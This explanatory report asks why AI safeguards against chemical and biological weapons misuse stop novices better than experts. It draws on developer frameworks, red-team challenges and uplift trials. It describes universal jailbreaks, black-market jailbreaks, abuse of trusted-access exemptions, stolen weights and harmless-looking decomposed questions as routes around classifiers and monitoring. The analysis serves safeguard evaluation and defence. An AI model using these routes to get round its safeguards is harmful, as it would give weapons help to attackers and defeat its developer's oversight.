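# Why AI safeguards against weapons misuse stop novices better than experts

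## What are these safeguards, and who counts as a novice or an expert?

Companies that build large AI models try to keep them from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The measures they use while a model is in service are called deployment safeguards, and they are separate from the security that keeps thieves from copying the model itself. Developers also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protection before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detailed documents on the subject than other developers. At both companies, the first weapons threshold concerns help to novices, meaning people with a basic technical education and no training in making the weapon. The next threshold concerns help to experts, or weapons of a new kind. Biology gets most of the attention because both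 companies treat a biological attack as among the worst things a user could attempt.

Two claims about this arrangement need testing, and they require different evidence. The first is that the safeguards stop unskilled people more reliably than they stop experts. Tests and records of misuse can show whether this is true. The second is that developers put their first threshold at novices partly because workable safeguards exist at that level. Testing this requires evidence of the developers' reasoning, since they may have had other reasons, such as the number of novices. Safeguards could work best against novices even if no developer considered that when choosing the threshold.

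### Four safeguards

The earliest safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model before release to decline harmful requests or answer only the harmless part. Developers can set different limits for different users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, reports that Astra was trained to refuse a broader range of dual-use questions (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) from users flagged as potentially high risk.

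A classifier is a separate automated system that scans requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. In a plan from October 2024, Anthropic described one classifier for what the user types and another for what the model writes. The second updates its score word by word, so it can block an answer before it is finished.

Account monitoring works more slowly and covers more of a user's history. Staff and automated tools review activity over time and can investigate, restrict or ban an account. Part of Anthropic's 2024 plan was for a small, inexpensive model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model for closer analysis, with human reviewers for the hard cases.

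Vetted access, by contrast, loosens restrictions. The developer checks who a user is and why they need more access, then gives them a model with fewer limits. For example, on 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights (the numbers that fix how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, with no further training. The two differ only in what they will answer and who may use them. On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, while Astra refused 29.2%. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons. To get access, an organisation must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who logs in.

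A harmless request shows how the safeguards work together. Suppose a home cook asks a chatbot how long to heat jars of green beans to prevent botulism. A crude keyword filter might block the question, but a classifier that reads the whole sentence should score it as food safety and let it through. The model has no reason to refuse, so it answers. A second classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and finds nothing to block. If an automated review later checks the account, it finds only recipes. The cook doesn't need vetted access, but a food-testing laboratory whose staff ask about toxins all day and keep getting blocked could apply for a version with looser limits.

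Developers stack these measures because they expect each one to fail sometimes. OpenAI lists similar measures for cyber misuse: trained refusals, classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption". The layers can differ considerably in what they catch. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that an OpenAI model tested without the classifier layer occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

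### Uplift, jailbreaks and open-weight models

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of success above what it would be without the model. Suppose someone would succeed once in a thousand attempts alone and once in a hundred with a model. The uplift is then nine in a thousand. Uplift depends on the resources and knowledge a person already has. Someone with a search engine and a university library has a better chance without the model than someone with neither, and an expert has a better chance still, so the same answer can give one user a lot of uplift and another almost none.

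A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's Astra card uses the term only for prompts that defeat refusal training, and its jailbreak tests leave out the classifiers that run in the public product. Results from such tests cover only one layer of the safeguards. A jailbreak is universal when one method works for most questions in a domain. This matters for weapons because a long project raises many questions, and devising a new jailbreak for each takes far more effort than reusing one.

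Everything so far assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers. But anyone can download, run and alter the files of an open-weight model. Users who do so don't have to run the developer's classifiers, and the developer has no accounts to monitor. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but users can alter that too.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI word their thresholds

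Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, called the novice threshold CBRN-3. A model reached this threshold if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons". The expert threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states that already had expert teams, such as designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing processes.

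Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, describes the novice in almost the same words, including the undergraduate degree. The threshold now covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's documents for particular models call this threshold CB-1 and the expert threshold CB-2.

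The expert threshold has changed much more. A model now reaches it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to make novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic considers the lack of that expertise the main barrier to such weapons. The test is whether the model would let a well-resourced team take a new agent from design through to deployment, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"). Such a team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes. The comparison is with a world that has no AI models better than those of 2023, and the test covers weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The definition no longer includes state programmes. The people who stand to gain are already trained scientists who lack a specialist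 at the very top of the field.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets one threshold for novices and another for experts. A model reaches the novice threshold, High, if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". This assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the expert threshold, Critical, if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI handles nuclear and radiological risks separately, as a research area without thresholds of this kind.

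These definitions were still in use in autumn 2026, although OpenAI has said they will change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had announced a new framework on 18 August. The Astra card, from September, still uses High and Critical in essentially the 2025 sense, and OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 on the same scale in late October.

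Other developers classify actors differently. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defined its first CBRN level as help to low- and medium-resourced actors. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 had one threat scenario for low- and moderate-skill actors and another for high-skill ones.

The word "novice" is a little misleading. Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as worried about people "with little to no scientific expertise", which is looser than the framework's "basic relevant technical background". Someone who dropped science at sixteen is below the level either company describes. The definitions also don't specify how many novices a model has to help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The objection is fair, because those two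 readings describe very different dangers.

OpenAI's High and Critical definitions also leave a gap between them. A trained microbiologist who wants help with a known weapon is too skilled for the High definition, and the weapon is too familiar for the part of Critical that mentions experts. The safeguards OpenAI puts in place at High still apply to that person's requests.

### Weapons skill and evasion skill

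These descriptions cover a person's scientific knowledge, money and staff, but not their evasion skill, which is the ability to get past a model's safeguards. A professional hacker with an undergraduate computer science degree and no laboratory experience counts as a novice under Anthropic's definition, because computer science is a STEM subject. The word "relevant" in OpenAI's definition might exclude the hacker, but only because they know too little biology.

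OpenAI's tests for the novice threshold estimate what a model could do for someone if it never refused. For Astra, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and practical know-how, on the theory that this is a main bottleneck for novices. It also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, past the 80% mark that OpenAI uses as an indication of High capability. The adjustment is sensible, because a refusal can hide knowledge that a jailbreak would bring out. But it means that the "novice" in the assessment is someone with little weapons skill whom the model never refuses. The threshold doesn't measure whether a real novice could get past the refusals.

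Anthropic's current policy does address evasion, in the columns that set out the protection each threshold calls for. At the novice threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The standard is higher at the expert threshold, where "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". Anthropic evidently expects better-funded attackers to be better at jailbreaking. That is plausible for a team that can hire people, but much less obvious for a lone scientist, because training in virology doesn't teach someone how to trick a chatbot.

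Treating the two skills as separate gives four types of attacker. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Low evasion skill | High evasion skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Low weapons skill** | A recent chemistry graduate who types questions in plainly and gives up when the model refuses | A software security professional who breaks AI safeguards for a living and has never worked in a laboratory |
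| **High weapons skill** | A career microbiologist who has never tried to get round a refusal | An expert-backed team that includes both trained biologists and people who attack AI systems |

People can move across the table without learning anything. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the chemistry graduate can copy it and benefit from that person's skill for as long as the jailbreak works. A novice can also benefit from someone else's skill by paying for help. Weapons skill is harder to acquire this way, at least the part that comes from laboratory practice, and developers fear that a model might supply some of it.

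As the table shows, a fair test of the first claim would have to vary only weapons skill. Comparing the graduate with the expert-backed team changes both weapons skill and hacking skill. If the safeguards stop the graduate but not the team, the reason may be the team's knowledge of biology, which lets its members ask for less and in more innocent terms, or it may be the team's hackers. To tell these apart, a tester would have to compare the graduate with the microbiologist, or the security professional with the team.

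## What must an attacker have to get past each safeguard?

Depending on the safeguard, someone who wants weapons help from an AI model may need some mix of time, skill at evasion, a credible identity, and enough scientific knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one. Scientific training teaches people to judge answers and often comes with a credible identity, but it doesn't teach them to evade safeguards.

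### Refusals and classifiers

Once somebody has published a universal jailbreak, an attacker needs just a search engine and a few minutes to get past a model protected only by refusal training. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers protections for models that may have reached the novice threshold, describes a time when universal jailbreaks were "widely accessible and easy for almost anyone to use". Refusals stopped people who asked plainly and gave up, but a novice who looked for a bypass could get through as easily as an expert who copied the same prompt. There was therefore little reason to expect refusal training alone to stop novices more often than experts.

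In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection each layer adds. They tested several versions of the system on a sample of prompts that outside testers had written to attack a guarded model. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against the unguarded model, and about 14% against a model with refusal training. A classifier on the user's requests cut the figure to 2%, and adding another on the model's answers cut it to 0.5%.

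The 16% looks low for a model with no safeguards, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers, so even fully cooperative answers often lacked the harmful detail. These prompts are therefore an odd test of refusal training. In a separate automated test on chemical weapons questions, Sharma and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on an unguarded model. Those attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training, and less than 5% of the time once they added classifiers.

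To beat refusal training, an attacker only has to get the model to cooperate. Beating classifiers as well takes a harmless-looking request that passes one classifier and an answer that passes another but still contains the dangerous detail. This is difficult because an innocent question tends to get a general answer. Evasion skill and time therefore matter a great deal, and the few testers who fully beat an early version of the classifiers needed at least 33 hours each.

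An attacker who fails to get past the classifiers may still get a reply, but from a weaker model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that requests in sensitive areas such as biology go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

Classifiers also offer no protection where they aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, which lasted eleven months. An attacker among those contractors would have needed no skill at beating classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) suspects that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have found a similar gap instead of using a jailbreak. Such gaps help anyone with access to them, whether or not they know any biology.

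### Accounts and identity

Account monitoring makes persistence riskier, because a person who asks about dangerous topics for months leaves a long history. After a ban, the attacker has to start again with a new account, but opening one takes little proof of identity. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The company suspended both for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A developer that can't check an ordinary user's nationality is unlikely to know whether that user has a doctorate in virology.

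Reviewers therefore have to go mostly by what the user asks, which favours scientists. Questions about viruses are normal in a virologist's account but look strange in the account of someone who asked for help with a marketing plan last month. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the cases of biological misuse that Anthropic made public in September 2026 involved scientific researchers.

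Vetted access depends almost entirely on identity. Anthropic exempts some users from its classifiers after manually reviewing their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), one large life-sciences firm could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them too. US government staff with security clearances could also use a version without the classifiers. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who can show they need one.

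A novice with no employer in the field has almost no chance of passing such a review, but a biologist at an approved company may pass it as part of the job, without any skill at evasion. Scientific credentials help an attacker more directly here than with any other safeguard.

### Dozens of questions over weeks or months

Anthropic designed its main safeguards on the assumption that a novice's project takes weeks to months and requires "substantial and persistent guidance, involving dozens of queries", according to its 2025 safeguards report. The company consulted Deloitte and SecureBio and drew on a workshop of experts. If the assumption is right, a jailbreak that gets one answer and then fails is of little use. The attacker needs a universal jailbreak, one that keeps working across many queries, and it has to leave the quality of the answers largely intact. Anthropic calls a jailbreak with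 both properties a "highly effective universal jailbreak", though it treats each property as a matter of degree.

Sharma and colleagues derive the same requirements from what a novice lacks. Novices need accurate answers every time, since they usually can't check a scientific claim. They need help with the great majority of the separate questions that come up, and they need specific instructions, because they can't work out the next step from general knowledge.

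The more questions an attacker needs answered, the less likely they are to get detailed answers to all of them. Sharma and colleagues sketch a process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. They based the 60% on their most successful tester. If partial answers are worthless, an attacker who needs help with ten steps has a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of getting it for all of them, while someone who needs help with only two has a 36% chance. They present the model as an illustration, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. The assumption that partial answers are worthless is also much closer to the truth for a novice than for an expert, who can often fill in the rest.

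Many jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse, and a novice may discover this only when the work fails. The testers in that study could learn which of their answers had reached the half-detail mark and then try once more. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real attacker would get less feedback, and that a typical user would lack the expertise to judge the answers alone. In one small Anthropic trial, novices with a working jailbreak wrote no better plans than novices with only the internet.

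Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its 2026 draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if its outputs mix good and bad material that only an expert can sort. A specialist could therefore use a jailbreak that would be a poor tool for a novice.

Most novices can't devise a universal jailbreak, so they depend on one someone else has published. Anthropic tries to keep these scarce and short-lived. By February 2026 it was paying outsiders up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak they reported, and it hires firms to watch forums and black markets. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can adjust the classifiers, which it said in 2025 often takes between one and ten days. Anthropic therefore expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. A novice with a 60-day project could then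 expect at most 6 to 12 days of access, perhaps with a different jailbreak each time.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that it knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025, a better result than it had predicted, but that privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards shortly after the model's release. Anthropic said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements could be true, because a bypass that works on only some questions isn't universal.

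### Seven routes to sustained help

The 2025 safeguards report lists seven ways someone might get lasting help with a weapon despite the safeguards. Anthropic doesn't sort them by the attacker's skill, so the last column of the table is an inference from what each route requires.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use a public universal jailbreak | A web search and good timing | Novices |
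| 2. Find a universal jailbreak and keep it private | High evasion skill and a lot of time | Skilled hackers, or a team that includes one |
| 3. Get a private jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market | Money, contacts and a willingness to risk exposure | Anyone with funds, so teams more than lone novices |
| 4. Exploit a trusted user's exemption | A credible identity, or a stolen access key | Experts at approved organisations, or hackers |
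| 5. Steal the model's weights | Very strong hacking ability | States and well-funded teams |
| 6. Use an unguarded copy made from weights that someone else stole | Access to the copy | Novices, if such a copy ever circulated |
| 7. Ask about seemingly harmless topics and use the answers in weapons work | Enough science to know what to ask and how to apply it | Experts |

Anthropic considers the first route by far the most likely and the other six unlikely. It says much of the goal of its stricter standard was to close the first. On the second route, an attacker would have to find a jailbreak well before any of the bounty hunters, hobbyists and professional testers looking for one, because Anthropic can fix it once one of them reports it. On the third, the attacker would have to buy a jailbreak from someone who sells only to people who keep quiet and don't claim the bounty themselves.

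Anthropic became slightly less confident in these judgements over the following months. In February 2026 it called the second route "plausible", but said that even extensive testing had found few universal jailbreaks and that many of them relied on overlapping weaknesses. It described abuse of trusted access as unlikely "though not implausible", and said it expected to grant more exemptions over time. The February list has eight routes, one of which the company redacted.

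An attacker needs neither weapons skill nor evasion skill on the first, third and sixth routes, because somebody else has already done the work that requires them. The third also takes money and contacts, which a lone novice may lack. Anthropic has put most of its effort into the first. The seventh suits an expert best, and both reports argue in a single sentence that it is unlikely to work because Anthropic designed its classifiers with such questions in mind. That may be right, but Anthropic gives much less support for this claim than for its work on public jailbreaks. If the safeguards do stop novices more reliably, it is partly because Anthropic aimed them at the route novices would take.

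### Why an expert needs less from the model

An expert who asks a model for help already knows how to do most of the work. A novice might need an explanation of every stage, including the vocabulary, while a trained microbiologist might be stuck on only one or two. The expert therefore has to get fewer requests past the classifiers and leaves a shorter history for anyone reviewing the account.

An expert also has less need for a jailbreak that preserves the quality of the model's answers. Suppose a jailbreak produces an answer with half the usual detail and one serious mistake. A novice would follow the mistake, but an expert may notice that it contradicts a textbook, and can then look up or work out the missing detail. So a jailbreak that Anthropic would reasonably class as badly degraded for a novice could still be useful to an expert.

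An expert often doesn't need a jailbreak. A vaccine researcher would want to know much of what a weapons scientist would, and an expert can ask for the general principle and apply it without help. A novice doesn't know which principle applies, so they have to ask about the actual goal. A classifier strict enough to stop the expert's questions would also stop a lot of medical research. Anthropic gave this as a reason for not extending its classifiers in February 2026 to every use that could help with novel weapons.

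Scientific expertise doesn't make someone good at jailbreaking, and Anthropic's draft severity scale scores expertise in the field separately from skill with language models. A microbiologist who asks a blatant question gets the same refusal as anyone else, but has the advantage of not needing to ask one.

An expert who gets more answers past the safeguards than a novice does not necessarily gain more uplift, since the expert might have found the same answers in a library within a week. The safeguards may be weakest against the people the model helps least, although a single missing piece of knowledge can hold up a whole project.

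### The chance of staying undetected

The more questions an attacker asks, the more chances the developer has to detect them. Suppose each query carries an independent 2% chance that the developer detects the attacker and shuts the project down. The chance of staying undetected after n queries is then 0.98^n. An expert who asks 5 questions has about a 90% chance of finishing undetected. A novice who asks 60 has about a 30% chance, and is more likely than not to be caught by about the 35th. The developer would catch the novice about seven times as often as the expert, even though it treats them identically.

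The 2% chance of detection per query is invented, and the size of the gap depends on it. At 0.2% per query, the novice's chance of staying undetected rises to about 89% and the expert's to 99%, so the gap is small. At 10%, the novice has almost no chance of staying undetected, while the expert still has a 59% chance. The expert's queries may also be less likely to be detected than the novice's, for the reasons given above about research questions, which would widen the gap.

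The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. A good universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards on every query. If 98% of attackers have a jailbreak that always works and 2% have one that always triggers detection, the average chance of detection per query is still 2%. But an attacker who gets past the safeguards on the first question will get past them on all the others, so the chance of staying undetected is 98% after either 5 questions or 60, and novices are no longer at a disadvantage because they need to ask more. Real cases fall between full independence and this extreme, and every public universal jailbreak moves them closer to this extreme. A developer that wants to stop novices therefore has a strong reason to look for universal jailbreaks in particular.

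A lack of independence can also help the developer. A reviewer may see nothing odd in any one question from an account but a clear pattern across forty, so later questions are more likely to expose the attacker than earlier ones. When the developer fixes a jailbreak, everyone who relied on it loses access at the same time.

Developers can measure what attackers achieve instead of assuming a fixed chance of success per query. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one way to do this. Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and testers try to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests the model fulfils against the time spent evading safeguards, then adjusts the curves for measures that the test leaves out, such as account bans. If every request needed its own bypass, a tester's curve would rise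 slowly and steadily. If a tester found a universal jailbreak, the curve would stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply. A novice who copied that jailbreak from a forum would skip the flat stretch.

### Could a novice get the whole plan in one session?

The calculations that put novices at a disadvantage all assume that they need many answers over a long time. Anthropic's 2025 report raises the possibility that a non-expert could instead get a detailed plan from the model in a short period and carry it out without further help. Anthropic said it was "not in a position to have a confident view" of how likely that was. It provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis because it expected people with months to spend on a project to gain far more from repeated advice. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic again said it was uncertain, and added that it would be less confident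 in its safeguards if short interactions did provide significant uplift.

A novice who needs five answers in one evening has the same odds as the expert in the detection example. A public jailbreak that works one day in ten would be enough for such a novice, provided they waited for the right day. Even "dozens of queries" needn't take weeks, since a person can type several dozen questions in an afternoon. Queries are spread out over time because steps in the work fail and the novice has to ask why. So the assumption depends on how many of a novice's questions can be written down in advance and how many arise only at the laboratory bench. OpenAI's tests for its novice threshold rest on a similar idea, that troubleshooting is a main bottleneck for beginners.

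Mowshowitz agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous, but thinks a single interaction could also help an attacker substantially, because the attacker may have only one bottleneck, or a small fixed set of them, that one conversation might remove. He also thinks Anthropic relies too heavily on its models' poor strategic judgement when it argues that one conversation wouldn't achieve much, since the attacker may only be missing a specific fact. This is a good objection, but it fits a trained person better than a beginner. Someone with a single bottleneck already has most of the necessary skills, while a true novice has many gaps and may not be able to identify which one is stopping them.

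Studies of novices give some support to each side. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on computer-based biology problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, so a beginner can gain a lot in a day or two. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants also reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. But such information falls well short of a weapons plan, and developers deliberately allow a lot of it. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best answers.

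*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed novices through complex tasks in a physical laboratory. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less confident that the models were helpful. The researchers suggest that using a model well may take more prompting skill than participants had gained from four hours of training and their own practice. They also warn that a model's high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much it can help someone with laboratory work.

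These results make it less likely that a novice could take one long answer into a laboratory and succeed. They are only indirect evidence for Anthropic's assumption, though, because the participants had weeks of access and still grew less impressed with the help. The models also date from mid-2025, and a newer one might write a plan that covers more of the ways a beginner could fail. Classifiers might still block a request for such a plan, but an account review or a fix for the jailbreak would often come after the novice had received the plan.

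## How have the safeguards held in tests against novices and skilled attackers?

Anthropic tested novices and skilled attackers separately. It gave the novices a working jailbreak and measured how good their plans for obtaining a virus were. It asked the skilled attackers to find jailbreaks themselves and gave them the questions to get answered, so their success depended far more on evasion skill than on scientific knowledge. Neither test had trained biologists and novices try to get past the same safeguards, which would be the fairest way to check whether the safeguards stop one group more reliably than the other.

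### A trial of novices with an expert's jailbreak

In a trial it reported in May 2025, Anthropic asked 24 people with backgrounds in science or technology but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They had up to 16 hours over two or three days. Eight could use only internet search tools, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model along with a tool that applied a jailbreak from an expert tester. Graders with long biosecurity experience scored the plans against fixed criteria.

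The group using the jailbroken model wrote plans that scored about the same as those of the internet group, and the group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. If the jailbreak had left the model's answers intact, its users should have matched the unguarded group. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak made the model much less capable, and warned readers not to assume the same of every jailbreak.

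The trial separates weapons skill from evasion skill unusually well because participants didn't need to know how to trick a model. The tool did it for them, as a jailbreak copied from a forum would for a chemistry graduate. The tool got them answers about virology but didn't give them a noticeably better plan.

But eight people is a very small group. With two groups of eight, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A gap that wide would put the average member of one group ahead of roughly 93% of the other. The jailbreak could therefore have given moderate help that the trial was too small to detect. The unguarded group's advantage is a more reliable finding, because it was large enough to detect even with so few people.

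The jailbreak group also had trouble reaching the models and the tool at first, so Anthropic gave its members a third day. The extra time makes their poor scores more surprising, but the technical problems could help explain them. Anthropic confirmed that participants could get answers about virology from the tool, and it worked with anyone who reported errors. Participants may still have written worse plans because the software was clumsy, and the scores can't separate that effect from the effect of the jailbroken model itself.

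Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the trial in a report arguing that its safeguards were good enough. An independent group could repeat the trial with more people and several jailbreaks, and could also give the jailbreak Anthropic tested to trained microbiologists. If they wrote much better plans than microbiologists with only the internet, that would be good evidence that experts can use answers too damaged to help a novice. Anthropic's trial had no microbiologists using the jailbreak, so we can't tell from it whether the jailbreak would have been equally useless to an expert.

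Most novices wouldn't have a jailbreak, so the relevant evidence for them is how the safeguards handle ordinary prompts. Before release, Anthropic ran material from an internal trial on planning an attack through its classifiers, which blocked every prompt or the answer to it. The classifiers blocked 72.3% of a virology troubleshooting test and 64.6% of WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic hadn't expected to block all of these questions, because both sets deliberately exclude the most dangerous material. A novice who asks directly for help with an attack will probably be blocked, but many questions less directly related to weapons still get answered, and an expert is better able to use those answers.

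### Novices with ordinary public models

A larger trial seems to contradict Anthropic's. Zhang found that 89.6% of the novices who used AI models on computer-based biology problems gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that current techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

This result comes from notes of at least a paragraph that participants wrote after each task about how the work had gone. They weren't asked about safeguards, and the suggested topics included moments when a model was unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but not refusals. An AI model then read the notes and marked any that described difficulty in getting past safeguards. A participant who met a refusal and simply switched to a different model might not have mentioned it.

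The results are also a reason to distrust the marking as a measure of how often chatbots refuse. It found refusals in the notes of 24.7% of participants with AI models and 22.1% of the control group, who weren't allowed to use any. Some controls may have been recalling other tasks, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without models. If that isn't the explanation, the annotating model marked refusals that hadn't happened.

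Most participants weren't facing the kind of classifiers that Anthropic had tested. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the model in the study with Anthropic's stricter protections, which became available halfway through. Much of the work also consisted of difficult but ordinary laboratory questions that a developer might well want its model to answer, so a novice who got help with them hadn't necessarily defeated a safeguard.

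One task, a long virology design problem, came closer to real misuse. When Zhang gave it directly to four models, two of them refused most or all of the prompts. It was also the only one of the eight problem sets on which novices with models did no better than novices without them. Those with models averaged 0.534 and those without averaged 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. Refusals may have contributed to this result. Zhang offers another explanation, that everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the task became mostly a matter of reading it. Participants could also switch from a model that refused to one that didn't, as anybody outside a study can. That makes one company's refusals less useful if a rival's equally capable model answers.

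The participants were novices only in biology. Some already had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, and according to the paper, the group included "expert red teamers", people who attack systems to test them. The ease with which participants got past the safeguards may reflect their skill at evasion more than what an ordinary science graduate could do.

The trial is more informative about whether novices can judge the answers they get. Of those with models, 83.1% tried to verify what a model had told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed or had to be compared. Yet when they said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 0.45 on average. These answers came from models in normal use, and a jailbreak that adds mistakes would give novices even more errors to catch. Zhang suggests that misleading answers may therefore deter misuse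 better than refusals, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible wrong answer pursues something that won't work. The novices in Anthropic's trial may have been in that position, with a tool that appeared to work but did not improve their plans.

### Hours of work by skilled testers

Anthropic opened an early version of its classifiers to the public to see how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak. It set eight questions about chemical weapons and supplied a grader that scored each answer for detail. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four did so on all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

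Four in 339 is about 1.2%. The success rate among everyone who tried must have been lower, because the 339 excludes people who failed the first question. But some of the other 335 may have stopped because they were bored or busy, so the figure may understate how many people were able to finish.

The successful methods also needed more reworking than the word "universal" suggests. Testers who had already answered seven questions still spent at least three hours of active work on the last one. The sixth question took them at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. A real attacker would have no grader, so the hours spent in the challenge probably understate the work an attack would take, especially for novices.

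In an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That averages about seven and a half hours each, less than a quarter of the time that the fastest of the four winners of the public challenge needed. Effort was surely uneven, and a few testers may have worked far longer, but the total alone doesn't show that a determined individual would have failed.

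None of these people attacked the classifiers that Anthropic later released. Those were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. The public challenge used chemistry questions, whereas the later bug bounty was about biology, and some questions are harder to jailbreak than others.

Automated tests gave the opposite result. Anthropic collected attacks from its earlier outside testing that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1% of them, and the version intended for release blocked 98.3%. Anthropic also built 10,000 examples by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, and the new version blocked 99.7%, missing about 30. These are good results against known attacks, but a skilled attacker's main advantage is the ability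 to devise new ones.

### How much detail the jailbroken answers lost

The answers testers got in the public challenge were usually less detailed than the unguarded model's. Anthropic gave points for details that came up often in the unguarded model's answers. The table compares the average score of jailbreaks that passed with that of the unguarded model.

| Question | Pass mark | Successful jailbreaks | Unguarded model |
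|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Across all eight questions, the jailbreaks earned about 69% of the unguarded model's points. They did slightly better than the unguarded model on question 2, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as "consistently much higher".

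On six of the eight questions, the jailbreak scores were within 0.2 points of the pass mark. Anthropic says this is probably because testers moved on as soon as they passed and had no reason to improve their answers. The scores therefore depend heavily on where Anthropic set the pass marks, and they don't show the best a jailbreak could achieve. On question 6, testers went well past the mark but still reached only 62.5% of the score without safeguards.

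Scoring answers by points for detail also ignores errors, which matter a great deal to a novice. An answer with six correct details gets the same score whether the rest is accurate or nonsense. The score doesn't show whether a trained chemist could fill in the missing details, either.

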